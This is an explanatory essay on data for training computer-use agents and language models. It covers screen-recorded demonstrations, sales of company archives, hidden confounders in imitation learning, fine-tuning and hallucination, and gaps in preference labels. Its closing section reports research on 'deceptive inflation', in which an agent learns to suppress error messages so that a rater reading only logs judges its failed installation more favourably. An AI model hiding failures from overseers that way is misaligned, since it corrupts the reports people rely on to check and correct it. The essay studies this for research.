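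About a quarter of the human activities in the study involved AI tools. The freelancers had permission to use them, but paid annotators often don't. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors had lost their jobs for doing so. If an annotator submits only text, a buyer may not be able to tell how much of it a person wrote. A screen recording makes AI use easier to spot, unless the annotator uses it on a second device.

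Even the Upwork jobs came with fixed instructions and the necessary files already in place. Such tasks lack several features of ordinary work, most obviously a stake in the result. Nobody will pay an invoice made for AgentNet, and its reviewers graded tasks on clear goals, diversity and complexity. An annotator therefore had little reason to check the address twice or wait until morning to send an awkward message, while Maria has good reason to, because the customer will phone her again if she gets it wrong.

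Personalised desktops restore some of the history behind a task, but they don't provide colleagues to ask. AgentNet's applications include Slack and Gmail, but an annotator working alone can't message anyone who remembers what the carrier did last time.

Recordings of a single task also leave out most interruptions, because they start and stop with the task. A bookkeeper may leave an invoice half finished, spend an hour on something else, and come back having learned that the order has changed.

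Recordings can also miss the decision to do nothing. Suppose another customer complains about cracked doors, and Maria sees that the firm has already refunded him. She should leave the invoice alone. This takes perhaps two clicks, so AgentNet's five-step minimum would exclude it. The problem is the minimum rather than the format, which lets a demonstration end in "failure" as well as "success". Collectors could accept short recordings in which the person correctly changes nothing, and pay the same for them, but they would have to guard against people submitting only these.

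Researchers can publish contrived tasks, repeat them and check the answers without exposing anyone's customer data. These tasks also work for teaching basic computer use. When Wang and colleagues increased their training set from 7,000 demonstrations to 27,000, one model's success rate on the OSWorld benchmark rose from 9.8% to 18.5%, even though most of the extra recordings came from different operating systems. The objection to contrived tasks is that they leave out other things an agent needs to know once it can use the software.

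### Buying the real thing

Several AI companies now look for records of work that somebody needed done. It's less clear how they use these records. The reports that OpenAI asks contractors for files from past jobs all go back to one Wired story. Outlook Business wrote that the files help to train and evaluate models, but El.kz's *OpenAI is asking contractors to upload work from past jobs* (2026) mentions only evaluation, with the human work as a baseline. Either way, a finished presentation and the request behind it come from a job with a real client and deadline, but the drafts and the client's reaction are missing unless someone asks for them too. Contractors are also supposed to remove confidential material before uploading the files, and OpenAI gives them a tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" to do it.

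Archives of whole companies contain much more. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives*, which relays a Forbes report, describes closed startups selling their internal messages. SimpleClosure, a firm that winds down startups, has handled more than 150 deals through its data marketplace, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). One founder got about $25,000 for his code and expected around $15,000 more for files and messages. 财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026) reports that Mercor offered up to $300,000 for the records of Warmly, a startup that had announced its sale eight days earlier, and that the founder refused.

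According to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026), brokers also approach companies in general, citing one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million for documents, emails, Slack messages, support tickets and, in some cases, call transcripts.

The records are attractive because they connect to one another. 财联社 gives the example of a support ticket from an employee who can't log in to a website. Engineers discuss the cause on Slack, an email records the solution, and a code repository shows the change. Similarly, an archive of Maria's firm might include a transcript of the customer's call and, three weeks later, the accountant's puzzled email about the missing doors. But it wouldn't show Maria changing the quantity, or anything that people settled by talking in person.

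Buyers may use the messages to build simulated workplaces where agents practise, rather than to train a model to imitate them. Surge AI builds such workplaces from company data, and beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data* describes another, a mock holding company called Roots, where agents practise financial services and managing complicated calendars. In these workplaces, history and colleagues' messages are part of the surroundings, and the agent still has to work out what to do with them.

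Archives have their own selection problem, because many come from companies that failed. In the largest known sale, a bankruptcy judge let Google buy Spirit Airlines' employee data for $10 million in November, after the airline shut down in May (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google*). Newsroom America lists 100 million emails and 500 million Teams messages, so the price was under two cents a message. AgentNet's annotators could refuse to take part, but Spirit's staff had written their messages long before anyone thought of selling them, and the flight attendants' union went to court over the sale.

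The union dropped its objection after Google agreed to remove identities and to exclude health and medical data, alcohol and drug test results, identification documents, and safety and disciplinary records. These are good protections, but they also remove some of the best evidence of what went wrong at the airline and what happened next, which most demonstrations lack. Removing identities can do similar damage on a smaller scale. If software blanks out customers' names instead of replacing each one with a consistent code, a model can't learn that the same customer has ordered doors for years without complaining.

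No company has released tests comparing real-world data with the alternatives, according to Newsroom America, so nobody outside the industry knows how much the data helps. The prices mostly show that buyers expect it to be useful.

### What could be kept

The table compares the main kinds of record. The answers to "Could it be stored?" show whether a collector could store the information with ordinary tools and the consent of the people involved.

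| Data type | What is stored | What is usually absent | Could it be stored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact screen trajectory (AgentNet) | Goal, one screenshot per action, clicks and typing | Pauses, pointer paths, the annotator's original goal, phone calls | Mostly yes. The first three cost almost nothing. Calls need the other person's consent. |
| Labelled screenshots (GroundCUA) | Screens before actions, with the name and position of each element | Why the person chose that element | Yes, if someone asks at the time, though made-up tasks may yield little. |
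| Continuous screen video (CUA-Suite) | Every frame, with timed mouse and keyboard input | Events off the screen, options considered, later consequences | Partly. Options need an interview, and consequences need real work and a follow-up. |
| Recording on a personalised desktop (Qwen-CUA) | Screens and actions, with files and history | Reasons at each step, what colleagues knew | Partly. Stopping to explain every step would slow people down. |
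| Finished file with the original request | The brief and the result | Drafts, sources consulted, the client's reaction | Often. Many programs already keep old versions. |
| Company archive | Messages, documents, tickets, code changes, sometimes call transcripts | Screen actions, unrecorded conversation, private staff records | Screen actions only if someone recorded them at the time. Staff records should mostly stay out. |

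Several of the gaps in the table are easy to fill, and buyers would benefit from knowing which ones a collector left unfilled. *Datasheets for Datasets* by Timnit Gebru and colleagues (2021), the best-known template for documenting a dataset, asks who collected the data, how the creators paid them, and whether anything is missing from individual records and why. The question about missing information excludes anything the creators removed on purpose, but another asks how they processed the data and whether they saved the raw version. Answering is voluntary, and the template has no specific question about what a demonstrator could see or hear that the recorder couldn't, which would have revealed Maria's phone call.

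There doesn't seem to be a good count of how often creators of computer-use datasets answer such questions, and the two best-documented projects here answer different ones. For AgentNet, Wang and colleagues give the number of annotators from each source, their native languages, the total cost and the working speed. A reader can work out from this what an annotator earned, but not how old they were. For CUA-Suite, Nayak and colleagues give annotators' ages, regions and education, and say that they paid by the hour, but not how much.

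Commercial buyers disclose far less. European law requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, like Anthropic's, but these summaries describe only broad kinds of sources, so nobody could use one to audit a particular set of recordings. The public knows what Google left out of the Spirit archive mainly because the airline went bankrupt and a union objected. When a company sells its archive privately, the buyer and seller usually don't disclose the terms.

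## What does a model learn when the cause of an action was not recorded?

Maria changed twelve doors to ten on an invoice because of a phone call. Recordings like hers capture only the screen, so a policy trained on them learns how often people cut a quantity but little about when they should. Suppose Maria cuts the quantity on one invoice in twenty. A policy that matches her rate will also cut one in twenty, more or less at random, and nearly every cut will be a mistake. A policy that always picks the most likely action will never cut a quantity, so it will overcharge every customer with a valid complaint.

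Statisticians call the phone call an unobserved confounder because it is missing from the data and influences both the action and how well the action turns out. A confounder doesn't always harm imitation, and researchers have worked out when it does.

### The tail light that the drone missed

The standard example comes from *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020). A developer wants to train a driving policy on drone footage of a highway, filmed from above. The footage shows each car's position and speed, but the drivers also watch the tail light of the car in front, which the drone can't record.

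In the simplest version, the traffic as seen from above is in one of two states, the light is on or off, and the driver either accelerates or doesn't. The right choice depends on both the traffic and the light, and the driver, who sees both, always makes it. The light can't be seen from the air and is equally likely to be on or off in either kind of traffic, so the footage shows drivers accelerating half the time in both. A clone reproduces this rate exactly and makes the right choice half the time. More footage makes the estimate of the rate more precise but doesn't improve the clone's choices.

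A developer could easily miss the problem. The footage contains no score for how well anyone drove, and if the developer checked the clone against new footage, it would accelerate exactly as often as the human drivers did.

Zhang and colleagues prove when imitation can succeed, assuming the developer knows which factors influence which others. Cloning works if the learner sees everything that influenced the expert's choice. It can also work when a factor is missing, as long as that factor affects the result only through the action or through things the learner does see. Suppose Maria saves invoices with a keyboard shortcut, except when she's holding a coffee and has to use the mouse. The recording doesn't show the coffee, but a clone that mixes the two methods at random saves the invoices just as well. The phone call is different because it also determines whether 10 is the right number.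 So an omission does harm only if the missing detail matters to the result as well as to the person's choice.

If the hidden factor affects both, and nothing the learner sees makes up for it, no method can guarantee that the learner will match the expert's results using only the recordings and the causal diagram, however many recordings there are. Zhang and colleagues found that the particular numbers in a dataset can sometimes make it possible to match those results anyway.

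### When the missing facts turn up later

If a developer gives the finished agent the information that the recordings lack, such as access to the firm's call log, the agent still has no examples of what people did with that information.

Suppose a supplier's staff gave a discount on 70% of recorded orders, but the recordings don't show which customers were in the trade and which were ordinary shoppers. An agent trained on the recordings can see each customer's type once it starts work, and 70% of its customers are in the trade. If the recordings had the same mix of customers and the staff followed a fixed rule based on customer type, the discounts must have gone to the trade. But if the recordings came from a branch where 70% of customers were ordinary shoppers, the discounts went to the shoppers, and an agent that gives them to the trade instead will get every order wrong.

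Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*. If the hidden context doesn't change how the world responds to an action, and its frequency may have shifted by an unknown amount, the same recordings can fit both the best possible policy and the worst. Imitation becomes feasible if the context affects how the world responds but not what counts as a good result, provided that the recordings include every kind of case the agent will meet. Most office work probably falls between these two cases. Recording which branch the orders came from, and its mix of customers, would have settled the discount example with almost no effort.

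### Why a longer history can make a clone worse

Another possible remedy is to let the policy see more of the trajectory, since people's earlier actions often reveal what they know. If Maria opens the delivery note before touching an invoice, something was probably wrong with the delivery. Seeing this helps a model predict her next action. But it can make the model perform worse when it acts for itself, because the history then contains the model's own earlier actions instead of Maria's.

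*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert correctly gives each box a 50% chance of being opened. Once it observes that the expert has opened box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty, also correctly. But if the model itself picks box 1 at random, it makes the same prediction, although the real chance of a prize is still 50%.

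An action is evidence about a hidden fact only if whoever chose the action knew the fact. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, write this as two formulas for the probability of the hidden context c, given everything that has happened so far. In both, s is the state and a the action at each past step, π_E(a | c, s) is the probability that the expert would take that action, and T is the probability of what happened next. The sign ∝ means that the results for all the possible contexts still have to be scaled so that they add up to 1. A cloned learner in effect uses

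p(c | history) ∝ p(c) × ∏ᵢ [ π_E(aᵢ | c, sᵢ) × T(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, c) ]

whereas a learner that is choosing its own actions should use

p(c | history) ∝ p(c) × ∏ᵢ T(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, c)

The only difference is the term for the expert's choices, which should be included while the expert is acting and dropped when the learner takes over.

Their test case, adapted from Ortega and colleagues, is a slot machine with five arms. One arm is correct for the whole session, and each pull returns a positive or negative signal. Suppose the expert pulls the correct arm 90% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time, and the machine flips the signal 40% of the time. The learner doesn't know which arm is correct, so it gives each a probability of 0.20. It picks one at random and gets a negative signal.

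| | Weight of the pulled arm | Weight of each other arm | New probability that the pulled arm is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner that ignores its own choice | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.08 / 0.56 = 0.14 |
| Cloned learner | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.072 | 0.2 × 0.025 × 0.6 = 0.003 | 0.072 / 0.084 = 0.86 |

After the arm fails, the probability that it is the correct one should drop from 0.20 to 0.14, but for the cloned learner it rises to 0.86. The failure cuts the arm's odds against each rival by a third, but the learner also counts its own pull as evidence. That multiplies the odds by 36, because an expert would be 36 times as likely to pull the arm if it were correct. The cloned learner will therefore pull the same arm again about 78% of the time. If that pull also fails, the probability rises to 0.99.

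With an expert this reliable, one failure outweighs the learner's own pull only if the machine flips fewer than about one signal in 37. Swamy and colleagues ran the five-arm problem for 2,000 steps with many combinations of expert error and signal error. The cloned learner either did as well as the expert or failed badly, and a small change in either error rate could switch the outcome, probably because of a threshold like this one. When it failed, it could keep pulling a random arm for ever, which is right one time in five. Demonstrations from a sloppier expert made failure less likely, because the learner's own pulls then counted for less. A learner using the second formula matched the expert in every setting where the signals carried any information.

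These learners applied the formulas exactly, so the experiment shows what flawless training on the recordings would produce. Ortega and colleagues had earlier run a smaller version with a weaker expert, who was right 60% of the time. In two of their three cloned runs, the learner had settled on a wrong arm after 20 rounds, while in all three runs with the corrected formula it ended up mostly pulling the right one.

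Swamy and colleagues also trained neural networks to control two simulated running robots, HalfCheetah and Ant. The expert, itself a trained policy, was given a target speed. The HalfCheetah learner received only a signal showing whether it was above or below that speed, while the Ant learner received the target speed after 200 steps. Each cloned learner trained on 25 demonstrations, and its input was either the current state alone or the current state plus the last five steps.

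The clones scored worse on both robots when given the extra history, even though it contains clues to the target. This is probably because the target speed can be inferred from an expert's recent movements but not from the learner's own. Learners trained with on-policy correction showed no such sharp drop, and with enough time the history helped them predict what the expert would have done. The evidence is thin, with two simulators and four runs each, but Swamy and colleagues cite several self-driving projects in which clones got stuck repeating their last steering, braking or acceleration.

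### How on-policy correction breaks the loop

With on-policy correction, the learner chooses the arms during training, and the expert writes down which arm they would have pulled. The learner might pull arm 3 in two sessions, while the expert writes down arm 1 in the first and arm 4 in the second. Apart from the signals they produced, the learner's earlier pulls are not evidence about the correct arm, so training gives it no reason to repeat them. Each session has to continue from the learner's own choice, even a bad one, because otherwise the history would contain the expert's choices again.

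The guarantee that Swamy and colleagues prove depends on several conditions. What the learner observes must eventually reveal the hidden context. If the machine flipped exactly half its signals, no method would work. The context must also last long enough for the learner to use what it has found out. The correct arm stays the same all session, but a tail light goes on and off, so learning its state a moment too late doesn't help with the next decision. The developer needs either an expert who will answer questions or an environment where the learner can practise, and the learner must be able to recover from its early mistakes.

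They illustrate the last condition with a cliff. Suppose a learner steps off the edge with probability 1/2 at the first step, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third, and so on. By step 999 the probability of this error has dropped to 1/1000, but the probability that the learner has survived all 999 steps is also only 1/1000. An agent that practises by sending real invoices faces a similar problem if customers leave after the first bad one.

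Ortega and colleagues explain why a bigger collection of recordings can't replace the expert. Suppose the learner picks arm 3 where the recorded expert picked arm 1. The recording doesn't show what the expert would have done next. The developer can't switch to another recording that starts with arm 3, because a different arm may have been correct in that one. This remains true even if the dataset contains every possible sequence. They conclude that "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions".

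They add that the problem is often small in practice. If the customer had complained by email and the recording included that email, a clone could read it and would not need to infer anything from its own typing.

On-policy correction also wouldn't give Maria's agent the information from the phone call. She might correct the agent to 10 on one invoice and leave 12 on another, and if the two screens look the same, the agent can't learn to tell them apart. It could usefully learn to ask her. But she never needs to ask, so corrections that record what she would have done will never include asking. Collectors would need to explain to her that she should instead advise the agent on what to do given what it can see.

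### Noise that nobody saw

In the examples so far, the expert saw something that the learner couldn't, but some influences are hidden from both. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) uses airline tickets to show the difference. The airline's experts consider the season and upcoming events when they set profit margins, but the dataset omits both. Ticket prices also depend on operating costs, which the experts don't know when they set the margin. A policy that copies the experts needs to account for the season, but it should ignore changes in operating costs.

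A model has trouble ignoring noise that lasts a while and affects both the situation and the action. Suppose a pilot is demonstrating how to fly a drone, and a gust pushes it left for several seconds while the pilot steers right. If the dataset records the drone's movements but not the pilot's stick inputs, it shows a drone that is already left of its course moving further left. A model trained to imitate that data could learn to do the same.

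Shao and colleagues treat each recorded action as the expert's intended action plus noise. If no gust lasts longer than k steps, then what the drone was doing k steps ago is unrelated to the current gust. Their method therefore trains one model to predict the recent part of a trajectory from the older part, which filters out the current gust, and then trains the policy on those predictions. Economists call this technique instrumental variables. It works only if the noise averages out to zero and its duration is roughly known. The longer the noise lasts, the less accurately the older part of the trajectory predicts the recent part, and the worse the policy becomes.

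In their simulations, which include a toy version of the airline, the method did better than earlier ones. It also works from fixed recordings, without consulting an expert. But it still infers what the expert saw from a history of the expert's actions. If Swamy and colleagues are right, a policy trained this way could still treat its own past actions as if they were an expert's.

Data collectors need different remedies for the two kinds of hidden influence. The airline's experts can say in an interview which festival they had in mind, but they can't supply a fuel cost they never knew. The accounts department could add that cost to the dataset a month later.

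### Writers who know more than the model

When a language model imitates a human writer, the hidden context includes whatever the writer knew or had just looked up. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a customer's correction that the menu has tacos instead, and then says cheeseburgers again. In text written by people, someone who states flatly what is on a menu has usually read it. Once the model has produced such a statement, it treats the statement as evidence of what is on the menu.

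The first mention of cheeseburgers needs a separate explanation, and Gao (2021), in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, offers one. When a person writes something that depends on a fact h, a model that doesn't have h can only average over the possibilities:

P(text) = Σₕ P(text | h) × P(h)

When the model produces text from this average, it in effect guesses a value for h and then writes as confidently as someone who knew it. It will also ask questions only as often as the person did, even though it has more to ask about. Gao's main worry is that if a developer forgets to supply some piece of information, the model gives no sign that anything is missing. A model that knows more than the writer can also gather information it doesn't need, because the writer had to gather it.

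John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the idea to fine-tuning in a 2023 talk that The Decoder summarised. Suppose a dataset includes a question about the genre of Star Wars, with the answer "Sci-Fi". The model already knows this, so it learns to answer questions with what it knows. Another question is about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, with the answer "Solo". If the model has no knowledge of the film, it learns to produce a title without knowing it. Both answers are correct, and the person who wrote them can't tell which ones the model knew. Schulman expected the same problem when developers train a small model on a larger model's answers.

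Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, argues that it is harmless if the model merely memorises "Solo". The problem arises if the model generalises from this example, as the developer wants it to do with every other example.

Professional demonstrations probably contain many actions whose causes were not recorded. Katya spent hours on each task, and a lawyer with that much time will look things up. If the dataset keeps only the finished answer, the training example contains the question and an exact citation but not the search that produced it. By Schulman's argument, training on such examples could teach a model to make up citations, even if the lawyer checked every one.

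Some of Goldberg's readers asked why a model wouldn't simply learn that the film is called "Solo". Another objected that in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, models trained on demonstrations made things up less often than both the original model and models further trained with reinforcement learning. Someone replied that the comparison with reinforcement learning held only for the largest model. According to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), the effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback on fabrication is still in dispute.

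### What happens when training adds new facts

The model does eventually learn the title, but it gets worse at answering other questions. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model, a large set of factual questions, many times each. They called a fact unknown if the model never got it right. Then they fine-tuned the model on datasets with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

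The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. The unknown facts did little harm while it had learned only a few of them, so stopping training early avoided most of the damage. As it learned more of them, its test accuracy fell in proportion, by up to about 8 percentage points in the fitted equation. Learning the known facts raised accuracy by up to 7 points. Unknown facts also reduced accuracy on kinds of question that weren't in the training data. In the worst case, a model was trained only on unknown facts, and its accuracy on questions it had reliably got right before fine-tuning fell from 96% to 56% during training.

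Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". When half the dataset was unknown and training was stopped early, the model trained on the original answers answered every test question and got 43 in 100 right. The model trained on the relabelled data answered 59 in 100 and got about 36 of those right. It gave about seven fewer correct answers and 35 fewer wrong ones, which is better for most professional uses.

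*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's answers to unfamiliar questions resemble the answers to unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. If those answers were confident and specific, the model makes up an answer that is also confident and specific. This is the result that most closely matches what Gao and Schulman predicted.

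Later work mostly confirms that training on unknown facts does harm. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists controlled studies that found this harm in short answers, in longer texts and in individual claims within instruction data. The developers of Meta's Llama 3 matched their fine-tuning examples to what the model already knew, as Gekhman and colleagues note. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes an easier remedy, which is to mix in a few known facts towards the end of training.

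The cause is more controversial, and Gekhman co-wrote the main challenge to Schulman's explanation, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026). Kaplan and colleagues reasoned that if training on unknown facts teaches a habit of unfounded answering, it shouldn't matter what the facts look like. They taught small models the countries of up to a million invented places. Some had names pieced together from real ones, like "Bergadena", and others had random codes. The models learned both sets completely. Learning a million realistic names cut accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, while learning a million codes cut it by at most 4. In tests with 10,000 places, which included names that were partly code, the models forgot more when the names looked more like real ones. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the new facts mostly overwrite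 similar old ones.

Kaplan and colleagues' result is strong evidence about forgetting, which probably accounts for much of the damage that Gekhman and colleagues measured in 2024. It is weaker evidence about fabrication as Gao and Schulman described it, because the test counts an error only when a model used to get the answer right. Schulman worried about the film the model had never heard of, and the test wouldn't count a title the model invented for it. Both effects could easily be real, because forgetting does not easily explain Kang and colleagues' result, nor does habit easily explain the gap between names and codes.

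Perfect demonstrations would not end fabrication either. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues on theoretical grounds that a model's initial training already encourages fabrication, and that later training makes it worse by penalising "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer.

The two explanations call for different fixes. To reduce forgetting, Kaplan and colleagues penalised the model for drifting from its own earlier answers, which cut the loss from about 15 points to 2 while the model still learned the new facts. A developer who only wants to teach a way of working can instead train only the network's attention layers. When Kaplan and colleagues tried this, the model learned the format of the task but almost none of the new facts. Neither method stops a model from learning to answer when it should look something up.

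To do that, the developer needs to know which facts the model lacks, and finding out takes many runs. Gekhman and colleagues ran their model about 170 times per question, more than 15 million times in all, and the results apply only to that model. A data company that sells the same answers to several developers would need a separate check for each one. Recording the writer's search along with the answer would be simpler, since a search is worth copying whether or not the model lacks the fact.

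## What do ratings and preference labels leave out?

A preference label records even less than a demonstration does. When a lawyer looks up a citation and writes an answer, the dataset at least includes the citation. But if a rater looks up the same citation while comparing two answers, the dataset records only which answer they chose, not whether they looked anything up.

### What one label contains

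According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), a preference dataset usually contains the texts and the verdict, often with a timestamp and sometimes with a rater ID. It usually doesn't show how long the rater spent, when they last had a break, how heavy their workload was or what they had read just before.

Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) is one of the fuller public datasets. Three to five raters compared each pair of answers, said whether the better one was slightly better, better or much better, and wrote down why. The researchers didn't allow ties because they wanted raters to look harder for differences, so even a rater with no preference had to choose an answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that labels range from firm preferences to choices with no preference behind them, and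 that the field doesn't yet have tools to tell them apart.

The Nvidia raters often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.489 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar verdicts on each pair, then dropped pairs where even these were far apart or cancelled out, which removed roughly 30% of the data. Agreement rose to 0.878. The filter probably removed many careless labels, but it would also discard a pair where one rater imagined a doctor asking the question and another imagined a patient. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research that treats such disagreement as information about ambiguous questions and differing values.

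The label doesn't show what the rater was trying to do, either. Coyne (2026) notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that designers rarely spell out the role they want raters' judgements to play. Raters might be extending the designers' judgement, supplying evidence, or exercising some authority of their own. A rater who dislikes long answers should set that preference aside when extending the designers' judgement, but probably not when exercising their own authority.

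Preference labels would be easier to interpret if datasets included the instructions given to raters, because instructions change what people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers picked a formula for how people compare behaviours, then trained raters or showed them extra information to bring their choices closer to it. These raters' choices fitted the formula better than a control group's.

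Expertise is hard to record as a single number. Some methods give each rater a reliability score, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the same person may be reliable on some prompts and much less so on others. Even an expert can be fooled by an answer they don't check. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for fluent wrong answers as a common error in this kind of data, and suggests fact-checking and expert labels as remedies. A yes-or-no field for whether the rater opened a source would be very easy to add.

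### Raters' working conditions

Raters may skip the check because they don't have time for it. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, offers some evidence from a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 interviews. Of the workers who received an estimated time for each task, more than half felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Workers also complained about unclear evaluation metrics, and 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Median pay was $15 an hour, far below the rates recruiters offer lawyers.

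AWU-CWA is a union and TechEquity campaigns on technology and work, so both have an interest in the findings, and people with grievances may have been more likely to respond. The workers also did many kinds of data work besides comparing answers. The survey is decent evidence that rushed labelling happens, but weak evidence of how common it is among raters in general, and it didn't measure how rushing affected the labels.

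Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk explain how pressure on raters could do lasting damage. Random slips mostly cancel out over many labels, but the effects of shared pressure do not. Suppose raters with enough time choose an accurate answer over a fluent one 60% of the time, and rushed raters only 40% of the time. If two-thirds of the labels come from rushed raters, the accurate answer wins just 47% of the comparisons, and the reward model gives the fluent one a higher score. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would make that result more certain. They are mainly concerned with stress and distress, and present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. If datasets stored the time spent on each label, anyone could begin to test it by comparing quick labels with slow ones.

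### How a reward model counts votes

Even careful raters with plenty of time produce conflicting labels if they have different situations in mind. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a standard reward model trained on such labels ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over all other options.

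Suppose a developer asks bookkeepers to compare three replies to a customer who reports cracked doors. Reply A immediately takes the cost of the doors off the bill, B asks for photographs first, and C refuses to reduce the bill. Sixty percent of the bookkeepers deal with customers they trust and rank A over B over C. The other 40% get a lot of false claims and rank B over C over A. The labels don't record which kind of customer each bookkeeper had in mind.

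| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reduce the bill | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B: ask for photographs | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C: refuse | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

A beats both B and C head to head, but B has the highest average win rate, so the reward model ranks B first. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these percentages gives B a score of about 0.31, A a score of 0 and C a score of −1.24. The model therefore predicts that people prefer B to A 58% of the time, although 60% preferred A.

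B isn't an absurd choice, since nobody ranks it last. But the right reply depends on the customer, and a model trained on this reward would ask everyone for photographs, even the customer who has bought doors from Maria's firm for years. A would have won if the developer had never generated C, even though nobody ranks C first. The proof assumes that raters compare every pair equally often. Real datasets may not meet that assumption, so the winner can also depend on which pairs the developer showed them.

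Voting rules can reward tactical voting, so a rater who understood the system would have a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who favour A pretended to like B least, B's average would drop to 0.4 and A would win.

Counting votes also ignores how much each voter cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on getting into college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. If mentioning the grant lowers satisfaction by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 50 points for the other 20%, average satisfaction rises by 9.2 points, but users still vote 80 to 20 against mentioning it. The researchers prove that no method can recover the average benefit in every case from comparisons alone,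 however many there are.

Hidden context does less harm when it only adds noise. If the noise has the same distribution for every option, and that distribution has no unusual shape, the reward model still ranks the options by their average benefit. A rater's wandering attention might add noise of this kind, but the difference between Maria's customers and the less honest ones doesn't, because it makes one of A and C better and the other worse.

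As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. The range is wide where the labels conflict. A developer can then train the policy on a score near the bottom of the range, which discourages answers that some raters would strongly object to.

They tested this on a public Anthropic dataset in which raters had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They pooled the halves and trained the reward model without labels showing which was which. They then tested it on pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into producing something harmful. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer in 25.1% of the pairs. The best version of their method, using pessimistic scores, did so in 13.4%, while its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared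 with 68.2% for the standard model. Without the pessimism, the same model preferred the harmful answer in 32.1% of the pairs, so the wider output did not help on its own. They did not train a chatbot with these scores.

In that dataset, a column recording which question each rater was answering would have let a developer train two reward models. Siththaranjan and colleagues agree that this would be ideal, and offer their method for cases where nobody recorded the difference. The method can detect a conflict and avoid it, but it can't determine whether the current customer is honest, so it would probably favour asking for photographs too.

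Later methods try to work out which type of person is choosing. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) trains a model to infer a new person's preferences from a few of their choices. After seeing several of Maria's choices, it might infer that she trusts her customers. *Hidden Consensus* warns that methods designed for diverse raters can still pick a single answer as the target when several would be acceptable.

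### When raters see only part of the work

In the example of the doors, the raters had information that the reward model lacked. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies the opposite problem, in which the model being trained has information that the raters lack. This is common with agents, because a lot of their work happens in the background and the rater sees only a report or a log.

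In one of their examples, an agent has to install graphics software, and the rater sees only a log of its commands. The agent can install the software normally, install it with error messages switched off, or leave it alone. To illustrate with invented numbers why hiding errors can benefit the agent, suppose that leaving the software alone is worth 0, a failed installation with a visible error is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because the user doesn't know about it.

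A rater who sees no message in the log has to guess what happened. If they think there's a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried, the log looks worth −0.6 to them. An honest failure looks worth −5, so they prefer the hidden one, and training makes hiding more likely. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation.

A suspicious rater causes a different problem. If the rater thinks a silent log means a hidden failure 90% of the time, they'll value silence at −5.4. The agent no longer benefits from hiding an error, but it also doesn't benefit from sensibly skipping software that probably won't install, since this produces the same silent log. It may then attempt the installation to avoid suspicion. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that the agent accepts a worse result to correct the rater's low opinion of its work. They compare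 it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, which leaves no time to plan the next week.

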